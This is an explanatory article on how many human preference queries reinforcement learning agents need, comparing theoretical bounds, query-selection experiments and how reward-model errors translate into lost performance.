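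The robustness of the reinforcement learning algorithm, g(ε), is the largest error in each reward that it can tolerate and still find an ε-optimal policy. For algorithms that treat every state separately, Wang and colleagues prove that g(ε) is at least ε/(4H). Errors of that size over H steps change a policy's total reward by at most ε/4. They can make the best policy look worse by that amount and another policy look better by the same amount, so they can lead to a loss of at most ε/2. If the algorithm comes within ε/2 of the best total on the rewards it receives, its policy is therefore within ε of the best total on the true rewards.

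### The two bounds in numbers

Take the earlier example of 1,000 states, 10 actions, 20 steps per episode and ε = 1, for which the formula for experience gives 1.6 billion steps. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of 10 features. With an expert who is right at least 80% of the time, Kong and Yang's formula gives

20 · 10² / 0.3² ≈ 22,000 queries

For comparisons between single steps, with α = 0.2 and g(ε) = ε/H = 0.05, the formula of Wang and colleagues gives

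10² / (0.2² · 0.05²) = 1,000,000 queries

At 4 seconds per answer, the good/bad labels would take about 25 hours and the comparisons about 1,100 hours. The table shows how the figures change when one quantity varies and the others stay fixed.

| Change | Queries, Kong and Yang | Queries, Wang and colleagues | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22,000 | 1 million | 1.6 billion |
| ε halved to 0.5 | 22,000 | 4 million | 6.4 billion |
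| States doubled to 2,000 | 22,000 | 1 million | 3.2 billion |
| Features doubled to 20 | 89,000 | 4 million | 1.6 billion |
| Episode length doubled to 40 | 44,000 | 4 million | 26 billion |

All these figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they are useful for comparison but not for planning a project. Including the squared logarithm of the dimension would alone multiply the 22,000 by about five. With the proven value g(ε) = ε/(4H), the million comparisons become 16 million. Kong and Yang's agent may also need many more steps than the table lists, since it explores before it has any information about the reward.

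In the table, doubling the number of states changes neither query count because the reward is assumed to be a sum of 10 features in both environments. If the agent had to learn every state's reward separately, the dimension would grow with the number of states, and so would the number of queries.

The number of queries is independent of ε only because of the margin. Wang and colleagues allow a reward to be any number between 0 and 1, so the agent has to estimate it to within about ε/H. Halving the permitted error then takes four times as many answers and four times as many steps, so the interface still needs about one comparison for every 1,600 steps. With Kong and Yang's algorithm, the same change lowers the query rate from one per 72,000 steps to one per 288,000.

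The difference between the two cases is gradual. Kong and Yang extend their theorem to rewards with several evenly spaced levels, such as bad, average and good. The margin is then the distance to the nearest boundary between levels, so it shrinks as the levels get closer together. With levels 0.1 apart, the margin is at most 0.05, and the formula gives at least 800,000 queries. The 22,000 figure is therefore low in large part because the person is asked a question with only two possible answers.

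The factor H in Kong and Yang's bound is easier to remove. If the same reward function applies at every position in the episode, the program could put all the recorded steps into one pool and learn a single function. That would take about 1,100 queries, by their result for one pool.

The million comparisons cover only about 10 different steps. The person compares each step with the reference about 100,000 times, and the theorem assumes that every answer is independent. A real person would remember the previous answer and repeat it. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a variant in which one person ranks many copies of the same two items. Following the algorithm literally would therefore require many people who all share the same σ and the same reward.

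### Related bounds

Other theorems about comparisons follow the same pattern. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates exploration from questions much as Kong and Yang do, but the person compares whole trajectories. The number of comparisons needed depends on the complexity of the reward function, not on the transitions. The analysis assumes no margin, and the number of comparisons grows as 1/ε².

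*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) gives a bound on the number of queries for choosing between two responses. The bound is of order d²/Δ² and does not depend on ε. Δ is a gap in reward between the best response and the others, and it plays a role similar to the margin. The algorithm requests a human preference only if its uncertainty about the pair is high. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) uses a similar rule for pairs of trajectories and proves a nearly optimal tradeoff between regret and the number of queries.

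Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also try to make such algorithms easier to run. They collect trajectory pairs in batches, so that several people can answer at the same time. In their experiments, the method was competitive with reinforcement learning on the true reward and used few comparisons.

For comparisons of whole trajectories, the query bound of Wang and colleagues' interface grows with the cube of the reward-class dimension. Their second algorithm learns from the comparisons directly, and its bound grows only linearly with that dimension, apart from the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. But it asks a question in every round of training, so the number of questions grows with the amount of experience, and the query bound also depends on the complexity of the transitions. The interface could therefore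 still need fewer answers in a complicated environment with a simple reward.

### Why the theorems do not cover deep networks

The examples above use weighted sums of known features, but the reward models for Atari are neural networks. Even a very small network can have an enormous eluder dimension.

*Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) proves this for a single ReLU unit, one of the basic parts of a modern network. The unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs it if it is positive, or outputs zero if it is not. With d inputs, its eluder dimension at tolerance η is at least

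( R / (4η) )^(d/2)

where R sets the scale of the function. For R = 1, η = 0.01 and 10 inputs, this is almost 10 million, while a plain weighted sum of 10 inputs has a dimension of order 10. Since both theorems square the dimension, their formulas would ask for about a hundred trillion queries or more. Under Kong and Yang's exact definition, which lets the tolerance shrink to zero, the dimension of the unit is infinite.

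The dimension is so large because a ReLU unit can be zero almost everywhere and positive in one small region of its inputs. A person could label millions of steps outside that region without revealing that it exists. The number of possible locations for such a region grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

The algorithms would also be hard to run with neural networks. To find the step with the most disagreement, the program has to consider every pair of candidates that fits the condition, and a large network has too many possible settings to search. The three predictors that Christiano and colleagues trained can be seen as a rough substitute, since their method compares three candidates instead of all of them.

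Kong and Yang describe their result as a theoretical validation of experiments such as PEBBLE, and leave tests with deep networks to future work. They prove that learning can take far fewer queries than steps when the reward has a simple known form, but the evidence that this is possible with a neural network still comes from the experiments.

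## When do the savings shrink or disappear?

A few thousand answers can be enough for billions of steps only if the reward is simple, the answers are reliable, and the agent knows how answers depend on rewards. If any of these conditions fails, the agent needs more answers, and in some cases no number is enough.

### A reward without structure

Suppose that each combination of state, action and position in the episode may be good or bad, independently of all the others. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 positions, the agent has to ask about all 200,000 combinations.

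A person who never made a mistake would need to give 200,000 answers. With an expert who is right at least 80% of the time, a margin Δ of 0.3, the agent has to repeat each question and take the majority answer. Hoeffding's inequality shows how many repetitions are enough. If n independent answers each count as 0 or 1, their average falls short of its expected value by t or more with a probability of at most exp(−2nt²). Count each right answer as 1. The expected share of right answers is at least 0.5 + Δ, and the majority can be wrong only if the actual share is 0.5 or less, which is a shortfall of at least Δ. Therefore

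P(majority is wrong) ≤ exp(−2nΔ²)

To keep the chance of any mistake among the 200,000 majorities below 5%, it is enough if each one is wrong with a probability of at most 0.05/200,000, or 1 in 4 million. This requires

n ≥ ln(4,000,000) / (2 · 0.3²) = 15.2 / 0.18 ≈ 84.5

So the agent needs 85 answers per combination, or 17 million in total. At 4 seconds each, they would take a person about nine years of full-time work. For a reward that is a weighted sum of 10 features, Kong and Yang's formula gave 22,000 answers, although this leaves out constants and logarithms.

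Even so, 17 million answers are only about 1% of the 1.6 billion steps given by the formula for experience, because the agent needs more data to learn where actions lead than to learn which ones are good. But the proportional saving no longer grows with the number of states. If that number doubles, the answers rise to about 36 million and the steps to 3.2 billion, so the answers are still about 1% of the steps.

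The general theorems give much higher query counts for this case. A table with a separate entry for each state and action has dimension S · A = 10,000, so H · dim²/Δ² comes to 22 billion queries, more than the number of steps. Wang and colleagues put the number of comparisons for such a table on the order of H²S²A²/(α²ε²), which is a trillion for ε = 1 and α = 0.2. Both formulas square the dimension because, in a general class of functions, small errors about many steps can add up. The entries of a table are independent, so asking about each one separately takes fewer queries.

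### Unreliable answers

The number of answers grows as 1/Δ², with or without structure. The table uses the same example as before, with 20 steps per episode.

| Margin Δ | Right answers on the hardest steps | Queries, 10 features | Queries, no structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 80% | 22,000 | 17 million |
| 0.10 | 60% | 200,000 | 150 million |
| 0.05 | 55% | 800,000 | 610 million |
| 0.02 | 52% | 5 million | 3.8 billion |

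In the last row, an agent without structure takes 1.6 billion steps but needs more answers than that, so the saving disappears.

If the number of questions is fixed, unreliable answers lower the agent's performance instead. In the simulation by Kong and Yang, lowering the margin from 0.1 to 0.02 increased the average shortfall tenfold. The largest shortfall, 0.05, was still modest, because the best possible total in that problem is at most 2.

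Part of this sensitivity comes from the way Kong and Yang define the reward. A step that the person would call good 51% of the time earns a reward of 1, while one at 49% earns 0. The agent therefore has to determine which side of 50% a step falls on, even when the person is nearly indifferent. If the reward were the probability itself, confusing these two steps would cause an error of only 0.02.

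The saving can also disappear under the weaker condition of Kong and Yang, which allows rare close calls. It requires that, for any policy and any position in the episode, the probability of reaching a step within η of one half is below c · η^b, where c and b are constants and b is at most 1. The algorithm then uses a margin of

Δ = (c · K)^(−1/b)

where K is the number of exploration episodes. At each position, the agent then meets a closer call less than once in K episodes on average. With c = b = 1 and a million episodes, the margin is one millionth, and the query formula gives 2 × 10^15 questions for only 20 million steps. Since K depends on the number of states and on ε, so does the number of questions. With b = 1, doubling the states can multiply it by up to 16, and so can halving ε.

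This figure is so large mostly because nearly every recorded label has to be right. The agent could instead keep a fixed margin η and accept wrong labels on steps within η of one half. These mistakes would change the predicted total of any policy by at most about H · c · η^b, so the agent could choose η from ε and H alone, whatever the number of states. Kong and Yang do not analyse this version.

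### An unknown link between rewards and answers

An agent that learns from comparisons may be unable to identify the best policy if it does not know σ. Wang and colleagues prove this with an example in which there are only two candidates for σ and the agent knows every transition and every comparison probability exactly.

Their proof uses three outcomes, which could be a spotless, a half-clean and a dirty room. People prefer spotless to half clean 70% of the time, half clean to dirty 80% of the time, and spotless to dirty 90.3% of the time. Two different curves fit these answers:

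| | Spotless | Half clean | Dirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards under the Bradley-Terry curve | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 |
| Rewards under a line that bends at a difference of 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |

Suppose a risky cleaning method leaves the room spotless 61% of the time and dirty 39% of the time, while a safe method always leaves it half clean. The risky method averages −0.024 under the first curve, so the safe method is better. Under the second curve it averages +0.005, so the risky method is better. More comparisons of these rooms would only confirm the same three percentages. (The proof as printed has the 61% and the 39% the other way round, which makes the safe method better under both curves. The argument works once they are exchanged.)

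In this example, the wrong choice loses only about 1% of the difference in reward between a spotless and a dirty room. The loss is larger if σ is a sign function, meaning that the person always picks the better outcome, however small the difference. In the earlier example of such a person, the wrong cleaning method lost 0.25 points, a sixth of the 1.5-point difference between the best and worst rooms.

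Both proofs rely on a policy's outcome being random. If each policy always led to the same outcome and the person compared whole episodes, a ranking would be enough for the agent to find the best outcome. The size of a difference in reward matters when the agent has to weigh a likely gain against a less likely loss, or add up the rewards of several steps.

### Preferences that fit no reward

Every method so far assumes that some reward function explains the answers, apart from random mistakes. Wang and colleagues point to experiments Amos Tversky published in 1969, in which people's preferences formed cycles. If someone usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function can reproduce those choices.

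The von Neumann winner is still a reasonable goal. It is a policy, possibly randomized, whose results the person prefers to any other policy's at least half the time. To find it when only the final state matters, Wang and colleagues train two copies of the agent against each other. After each episode, a person compares the two final states, and the program gives a reward of 1 to the winning copy and 0 to the other.

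This takes on the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes, each with one comparison, where ε is measured as a probability of winning. For 1,000 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 8 trillion comparisons. The person answers once for every 40 steps that the two copies take, and the number of answers grows with the square of the number of states. The method fits no reward model, so the agent cannot reuse an answer to score later steps.

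### Biased answers

Repeating a question 85 times helps only if the mistakes are independent. A person who misunderstands the task gives the same wrong answer each time, and a group of labellers may share the same misunderstanding.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, calculate what such bias costs. In each of K episodes, M sources compare the agent's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy. An ideal judge would prefer the agent with some probability p\*, while source m does so with a probability p_m. For each source, the differences between p_m and p\*, added up over all episodes, come to at most ω. Regret is the loss in the probability that the ideal judge prefers the agent. Shi and colleagues prove that in the worst case it is at least of order

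max( √(K/M), ω )

The first term falls as the number of sources, M, rises, because independent mistakes average out. The second term does not contain M. Suppose there are a million episodes and every source is off by one percentage point in each episode, so ω is 10,000. Going from one source to a hundred reduces the first term from 1,000 to 100, but the second term stays at 10,000.

The proof of the second term uses two possible worlds. In one, the ideal judge slightly favours action 1 over the reference, with a probability of 1/2 + ω/K, and is indifferent about action 2. In the other, the two actions are swapped. The sources answer at random in both worlds. Their total deviation is at most ω, because they are off by ω/K only when the agent takes the better action. Their answers look the same in both worlds, so any algorithm can only guess which action is better. It picks the worse one half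 the time and loses about ω/2 in total. More sources would not help, because their answers would also be random.

An agent that ignores the bias can do much worse. Shi and colleagues describe a problem where an algorithm that pools all labels and treats them as unbiased incurs regret of order ω · √K over K episodes. With ω = 100 and a million episodes, that is 100,000, compared with a lower bound of 1,000 for a single source. Their algorithm gives less weight to episodes where its estimates were still uncertain. If the agent knows the transitions and the reward is a weighted sum of features, its regret grows as the number of features times (√(K/M) + ω). The guarantee holds only if the designer supplies an upper limit on ω, and with biased labellers it is possible that nobody knows one.

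Bias does less harm when there is a margin. In Kong and Yang's setting, a labeller whose probability of answering "good" is off by less than the margin Δ still gives the right answer more often than not. If the margin is 0.3 and the bias is 0.1, a margin of 0.2 remains, and the agent needs at most 2.25 times as many answers as it would with an unbiased labeller.

### The price in interactions

Kong and Yang's agent asks few questions because it explores the environment before it knows anything about the reward. Wang and colleagues warn that this exploration is at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself, citing work on reward-free exploration by Chi Jin and colleagues (2020).

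An agent that has to be ready for any reward at all needs S times as many episodes as one that knows the reward, according to the proof by Ridel and Cohen described earlier. The agent of Kong and Yang has an easier job, because its reward is fixed before exploration starts, although the agent does not know it. When the agent treats each state separately, it needs on the order of

H⁴SA/ε² + H³S²A/ε

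episodes. Dividing this by H³SA/ε², the formula for a known reward, gives H + S · ε. With 1,000 states and 20 steps, exploring first therefore takes about 1,020 times as many episodes for ε = 1, 120 times as many for ε = 0.1, and 30 times as many for ε = 0.01. The factor of S is nearly the whole price when ε is 1, but it matters less as the agent aims for higher accuracy.

If the agent describes the environment by features, the amount of exploration needed no longer depends on S but grows with the cube of the reward-class dimension. Doubling that dimension then requires eight times as much exploration and four times as many questions.

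These extra steps can cost more than the questions they save. The Atari experiments cost $25 per 50 million steps. At that price, the 1.6 billion steps needed with a known reward would cost about $800, and 1,020 times as many steps would cost about $800,000. Wang and colleagues' interface needs no extra steps and about a million comparisons, which would cost $8,000 at the same minimum wage. The two methods assume different kinds of reward, and worst-case formulas without constants predict actual costs poorly, but the difference is about a factor of a hundred.

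Exploring first makes more sense if many tasks share the recordings. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the savings make up for the extra exploration after about 1,020 tasks for ε = 1 and 120 for ε = 0.1.

### Lower bounds on preference queries

The query counts from Kong and Yang and from Wang and colleagues are upper bounds, and lower bounds limit how far a better algorithm could reduce them.

The first term in the result of Shi and colleagues provides one. To prove it, they use a problem with d actions, of which one is slightly better than the rest, and no bias. The regret is at least of order √(dK/M), which is an average shortfall of √(d/(KM)) per episode. Since K · M is the total number of labels, an agent needs at least on the order of

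d / ε²

labels to bring the average shortfall down to ε. For numerical rewards that are weighted sums of d features, the bandit bound of Efroni and colleagues implies d²/ε².

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues need on the order of κ · d³/ε² comparisons, where κ is 1/α and α is the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve. The dependence on ε is the best possible, but the dependence on d could be improved. They calculate that the interface of Wang and colleagues needs κ² · d³/ε² comparisons. For single steps, κ is about 5, so the newer bound is about five times smaller. For whole episodes of 20 steps, κ is about 500 million, so neither formula gives a practical number of questions.

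A different bound applies to agents that must perform well while they learn. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a proof by Sekhari and colleagues (2023) that, in the worst case, keeping regret to order √T over T rounds takes at least on the order of T queries. To learn at this usual rate, an agent must therefore keep querying in a fixed share of rounds, as in a bandit with a limited budget.

These results are compatible with Kong and Yang's query count, which does not depend on ε. The proof by Shi and colleagues uses problems in which the better action's advantage is √(d/(KM)), up to a constant. This advantage shrinks as the number of labels grows, so a fixed margin rules such problems out.

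More flexible reward models can need far more labels. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, replace weighted sums of a few features with kernel models, which assume only that similar steps have similar rewards and similar consequences. These models are closer to neural networks. In each of K rounds, the agent runs two episodes and a person picks the better one. The regret is at most of order

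K^(1 − (β−1)² / (2β(β+1)))

where β is greater than 1 and rises with the smoothness of the functions. For β = 2, the average shortfall falls only as K^(−1/12), so halving it takes 4,096 times as many labels. For β = 10 it takes about 6.6 times as many, and for extremely smooth functions about four times, as with weighted sums. For a given degree of smoothness, β also gets closer to 1 as the number of dimensions of the states and actions rises. Pavlovic and colleagues prove only an upper bound, so another algorithm may learn faster.

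## Does it matter which steps the person is asked about?

A program that relies on the reward model to generalise may need even fewer human answers if it chooses its questions well. Researchers can measure the effect of this choice by comparing chosen questions with random ones while keeping the rest of the method the same. Few experiments do this cleanly, and their results vary by task.

### Four ways to choose a question

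Suppose a cleaning robot has time for one room per episode. A person has already scored some of its work, and two predictors, fitted to different samples of those scores, estimate what cleaning each room is worth:

| Room | Answers so far | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Hall | 2 | 2 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Cellar | 0 | −10 | 0 | −5 |

The robot cleans the kitchen because that room has the highest average. The program can now ask about one more room. For simplicity, we assume the answer will show which predictor is right about that room.

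One rule is to ask the person about the step where the predictions differ most. They differ by 10 points for the cellar and 5 for the hall, so the person is asked about the cellar. Christiano and colleagues used this rule in 2017, with three predictors, to choose which pairs of clips people would compare.

Optimal experimental design, a method from statistics, chooses questions based on what the person has already judged instead of on the predictions. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the weights that fit the answers so far lie in an ellipsoid around the best estimate. The program asks the question that shrinks this ellipsoid most. It adds to a matrix V after every answer, and the ellipsoid's volume is proportional to 1/√det(V). When each room has its own weight, det(V) is the product of one number per room, and each number is 1 plus the number of answers about that room. With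 10 answers about the kitchen, 2 about the hall and none about the cellar, det(V) is 11 × 3 × 1 = 33. One more answer would raise it to 36 for the kitchen, 44 for the hall and 66 for the cellar, so the program again asks about the cellar.

The expected value of information measures how much an answer would improve the robot's choice. The kitchen is better even if the cellar is worth 0, so asking about the cellar is worth nothing. If the hall turns out to be worth 7, the robot switches to it and gains 2 points. If it is worth 2, the robot stays in the kitchen. These two values are equally likely, so asking about the hall is worth 1 point per episode, and the program asks about the hall.

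A program can also limit its questions to the agent's current behaviour. In this example, it would ask about the kitchen an eleventh time and never find out that the hall may be better.

The question about the cellar removes the most uncertainty about the reward but cannot change the policy, since no good policy goes there. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) make this objection in *PB²* to methods that seek out uncertain regions, because those regions may be unrelated to what the agent can currently do. They also criticise programs that ask only about current behaviour, because this leaves blind spots in the reward model and the agent can get stuck with a mediocre policy.

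Christiano and colleagues say that the program should ideally choose queries by their expected value of information, but left this to future work. The rule is easy to apply to three rooms. For an Atari game, the program would have to calculate which policy the agent would learn after each possible answer. In one run, it drew about 55,000 candidate pairs, ten times as many as it showed to people. With two possible answers per pair and about a day per training run, an exact calculation would take about 110,000 days of computing.

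### Random questions in the 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested their disagreement rule by replacing it with random choice. They ran each robotics task five times with 700 scripted answers and each Atari game three times with 5,500. In some tasks, agents did better with random questions. The paper plots learning curves but gives no figures for the difference, and with so few runs, a small difference could be due to chance.

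Kong and Yang cite this paper, among others, for the claim that choosing queries actively works better in practice than sampling them uniformly. The paper supports that claim for some tasks at most.

Christiano and colleagues call their rule a crude approximation but do not explain why it failed where it did. The scripted teacher made no mistakes, so wrong answers to difficult questions were not the cause. The program may have asked about behaviour that did not matter, as with the robot's cellar. It also rated each pair separately, so the pairs with the most disagreement could have been near-copies of one another.

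Comparing the predictions of three neural networks may also be a poor way to find where the reward model is unreliable. Driss and colleagues found that predictors trained in the usual way soon become very similar. In their experiments, agents that each followed a different predictor performed about as well as a single agent that ignored uncertainty. If all the predictors make the same mistake, they agree, and nothing prompts the program to ask about it.

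The timing of the questions had a clearer effect. Agents performed poorly when they received all their labels at the start. Random questions avoided this problem because the program drew them from the agent's behaviour as it learned.

### When choosing well saves two-thirds of the answers

The clearest result in favour of selection comes from the small simulation by Kong and Yang. Their program needed about 70 answers to find a policy within 0.02 of the best possible total when it chose questions by how much the candidate reward functions disagreed, and about 200 when it drew questions uniformly from the same recorded steps. The two versions were otherwise identical.

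Disagreement is a much better guide in this simulation than in an Atari game, because the true reward function is one of the candidates and the program considers all of them instead of comparing three networks. The teacher is also unreliable, so the program needs several answers about the hardest steps. Choosing steps at random uses most of the answers on the steps that the agent recorded most often.

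This waste is worse when the important steps are rare. Suppose the cleaning robot damages something in one recorded step out of 200. If the program picks 200 steps at random, there is a 37% chance that none of them shows damage, and the program then learns nothing about damage from the person's answers. With Kong and Yang's rule, the program would ask about damage within its first few questions, because the candidates disagree about it. If damage occurred only once in 10,000 steps, random choice would need about 10,000 questions on average to reach one such step. Selection could therefore save much more than two-thirds of the answers in some tasks, if the agent has recorded the rare step and the candidates disagree about it.

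### Asking better questions or just fewer

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use optimal experimental design to choose which pairs of whole trajectories to ask the person about. The agent first collects a batch of pairs without asking for any preferences. It then selects pairs one at a time, taking earlier selections into account so that near-copies are less likely to be chosen. This method achieves at least about 63% of the largest possible information gain.

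The program stops asking once det(V) reaches the value it would have if the person had judged every pair in the batch once. For example, suppose the trajectories differ by one piece of dirt in nine pairs and by three broken objects in a tenth. Each answer adds the square of the difference to V, so all ten answers would give det(V) = (1 + 9) × (1 + 9) = 100. Three answers about dirt and three about the broken objects give (1 + 3) × (1 + 27) = 112, so the program stops after six questions. It can stop this early because it asks about the tenth pair three times, which helps only if a person's repeated answers are independent.

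Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. A program supplied the preferences, and the results cover ten runs. All their agents performed about as well as one trained on the true reward. The version with experimental design performed best and used significantly fewer questions than the versions that asked about every pair.

None of these versions asked about a random subset of the pairs, so the experiment shows that many of the questions were unnecessary, but not that experimental design was needed to choose which ones to leave out.

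Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, did include random choice. Their rule, SPARQ, decides when to ask based on the agent's progress. The agent asks for help if its performance has dropped by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps. It then has to wait before asking again. They tested four rules on a simulated robot arm that learned to pick up a cube over 50,000 steps:

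| When the agent asks | Success rate | Share of the query budget used | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 0 |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% | 1.33 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 0.63 |
| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 0.66 |

SPARQ and random choice both halved the number of questions compared with asking at every step, so the saving in this task came from asking less often. Muraleedharan and Anamika report that the agent learned faster and more steadily with SPARQ than with random questions. They attribute random choice's strong result to the simplicity of the task, in which the agent observes only the cube's two coordinates, so help is about equally useful at many moments.

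This is indirect evidence about reward models, because the experiment did not use one. The arm received a reward from the simulator throughout, and the scripted helper supplied better actions instead of judging the agent's own. The test covered only one task, and Muraleedharan and Anamika leave a study with several random seeds to future work.

### Better clips to choose from

A selection method can only choose from behaviour the agent has produced. If all the agent's clips look alike, even the best pair reveals little about the person's preferences, and the person may be unable to say which clip is better.

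Driss and colleagues therefore train three agents at once. One maximises r-hat. The other two also earn a bonus if a classifier can identify the acting agent from the states it visits, but only while their predicted return is at least 90% of the first agent's, so their behaviour stays reasonable as well as distinct. The person compares clips from different agents.

Driss and colleagues compared this method, PB², with several others, including QPA, which Xiao Hu and colleagues published in 2024. They consider QPA the best earlier method and are surprised that it still picks its questions at random, although only from the agent's current behaviour. The table gives the average return over five runs of a navigation task after 4 to 10 scripted answers. Values closer to zero are better.

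| Method | Where the questions come from | 4 answers | 6 answers | 8 answers | 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPA | Random clips of current behaviour | −406 | −285 | −235 | −112 |
| PEBBLE | Stored clips, including old ones | −324 | −156 | −196 | −165 |
| RUNE | An agent that explores where the reward is uncertain | −360 | −205 | −251 | −147 |
| PB² | Three agents that behave differently | −211 | −141 | −179 | −127 |

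QPA was the worst of these four methods with 4 answers and the best with 10. In a maze task, PB² was last after 8 answers and first after 20. Results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 165 points in the navigation task. The methods differ in more than how they choose questions, so these figures do not isolate the effect of that choice. They do show that choosing at random from recent clips can compete with more elaborate rules.

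The advantage of PB² was clearer when the teacher made mistakes. On a two-legged walking task, the scripted teacher answered at random whenever the returns of two clips were within 10% of each other. PB² reached a return of about 750, compared with about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. With a teacher that made no such mistakes, PB² and QPA performed about equally well across the walking and running tasks. Part of the benefit therefore comes from showing the teacher clips that are easy to tell apart, which a rule based only on the reward model's uncertainty does not select for.

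### How much selection adds

In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the agents received one answer for about every 9,100 steps. If choosing the questions and generalising from the answers had contributed equally, each would account for a factor of about 95, since 95 × 95 is roughly 9,000. Kong and Yang's simulation, which provides the only direct measurement against random choice, gives a factor of about 3 for choosing the questions. In the tasks where random questions worked better, none of the 2017 agents' saving came from the disagreement rule.

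The pole-balancing experiment also suggests that most of the saving comes from generalisation. The agent trained on the true reward received 4,915,200 rewards, while the agents that learned from preferences used at most 150 comparisons. These figures somewhat overstate the saving, since each answer covered two trajectories of 150 steps and the reward was a weighted sum of known features. Still, preference learning used about 33,000 times fewer judgments, even when the program asked about every pair.

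Choosing which steps to ask about accounted for more of the savings in Kong and Yang's simulation. The agent took 2,000 steps and needed about 200 answers when the questions were random, a 10-fold reduction. Selecting the questions reduced the number of answers by a further factor of 3. But the simulation had only about 70 different state-action pairs, so much of the 10-fold reduction came from the agent repeating the same steps.

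For deep networks, it remains uncertain how much the choice of questions contributes. Christiano and colleagues kept the number of answers fixed and compared the agents' scores. In any task where their rule for choosing questions helped, the test does not show how many randomly chosen questions would have produced the same score.

Cutting the number of queries by a factor of 3 would save $24 of labour in an Atari run, or about $330 if a specialist at $100 an hour gave the answers.

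## How much performance does an error in the reward model cost?

The agent maximises the learned reward r-hat instead of the true reward r, and r-hat is less accurate when it is trained on fewer human answers. Errors of the same size can be harmless or can lose the agent all the true reward it could have earned, depending on whether they affect the actions the agent takes.

### From errors on single steps to a lost total

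Let J(π) be the expected true total of a policy π, and let J-hat(π) be the total that r-hat predicts for it. The policy visits the same steps either way, so the two totals differ only by the errors on those steps:

|J(π) − J-hat(π)| ≤ err(π)

where err(π) is the expected sum of |r − r-hat| over one episode. In the corridor, the faulty r-hat gave +2 instead of −1 each time the robot bumped into the wall. The robot bumped into it 19 times, so the errors add up to 57, exactly the gap between its predicted total of 37 and its true total of −20.

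Let π\* be the best policy under the true reward and π-hat the best under r-hat. The agent's loss is

J(π\*) − J(π-hat) = [J(π\*) − J-hat(π\*)] + [J-hat(π\*) − J-hat(π-hat)] + [J-hat(π-hat) − J(π-hat)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π-hat has the highest predicted total of all policies. The other two brackets are at most err(π\*) and err(π-hat), so

loss ≤ err(π\*) + err(π-hat)

In the corridor, r-hat is correct all the way to the dock, so err(π\*) is zero and the loss is at most 57. The actual loss is 28, the difference between 8 and −20.

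If the error is at most e on every step, each sum is at most H · e, and the loss is at most 2 · H · e. With 100 steps and an error of at most 0.01 on each, the agent loses at most 2 points. So the agent finds an ε-optimal policy if the error is at most ε/(2H) on every step. The robustness condition g(ε) from the theorem on comparisons has the same form, but its constant is smaller because the learning algorithm also makes errors.

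*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a choice between two actions to show that the factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose the true reward is 0.52 per step for one action and 0.50 for the other, but r-hat predicts 0.51 for both. Each prediction is off by 0.01, and an agent that picks the worse action loses 0.02 per step, twice the error, or 2 points over 100 steps.

The same reasoning can confirm an improvement. If r-hat predicts that a new policy will earn 5 points more than the current one, and each predicted total is off by at most 1, the new policy truly earns at least 3 points more.

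### Errors that cost nothing, and errors that cost more

The bound describes the worst case. If r-hat is 0.5 too high on every step of a 100-step episode, each predicted total is 50 points too high, but the ranking of policies stays the same and the agent loses no performance. For tasks with a single decision, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, therefore subtract the average error over all the actions available in a situation from each action's error, so only errors in the differences between actions count.

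Errors in a learned model of the environment are more serious. An agent that plans from recorded steps, like the one Kong and Yang describe, has to estimate the transitions as well. If every reward is between 0 and 1 and each predicted transition probability distribution is off by at most p, Zhu and colleagues bound the gap between a policy's predicted and true totals by

H · e + p · H · (H − 1) / 2

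With 100 steps and both errors equal to 0.01, reward errors contribute at most 1 point and transition errors up to 49.5, because a wrong transition can affect every later step.

### A low average error is not enough

The 2 · H · e guarantee requires a limit on the error at every step the two policies visit. Developers usually measure the average error on labelled data, which is a weaker check.

Suppose an environment has 10,000 states, and each appears equally often in the data. The agent can go to any state at the start of an episode and stay there for 100 steps. The best state gives a reward of 0.9 per step. For one state, r-hat predicts a reward of 1 when the true reward is 0. Its predictions for all other states are correct.

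The agent goes straight to the flawed state and stays there, because the predicted reward of 1 is higher than the 0.9 it could get elsewhere. Over 100 steps, the reward model predicts 100 points, but the agent gets 0, while the best policy gets 90. The loss is this large even though the model's average error is only 1/10,000, which would add up to 0.01 points over 100 steps.

The average error applies to an agent that visits states as often as they appear in the data. But training moves the agent towards the states with the highest predictions, and a state that r-hat overrates is more likely to be among them. Underrating a state truly worth 0.5 by the same amount would have done no harm, since the agent would have had no reason to go there anyway.

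### Safe and unsafe data

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term error-regret mismatch for cases where a reward model has a small average error but leads to a policy with high regret. Regret ranges from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. Given a limit on average error and a limit on regret, a data distribution is safe if every reward model within the error limit on that distribution leads to a policy within the regret limit. It is unsafe if even one such model leads to a policy that exceeds the regret limit.

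One proof shows that if the data gives every possible step some probability, a low enough average error in the reward model makes the data safe. Another shows that for any fixed average error above zero, some realistic data distributions are unsafe.

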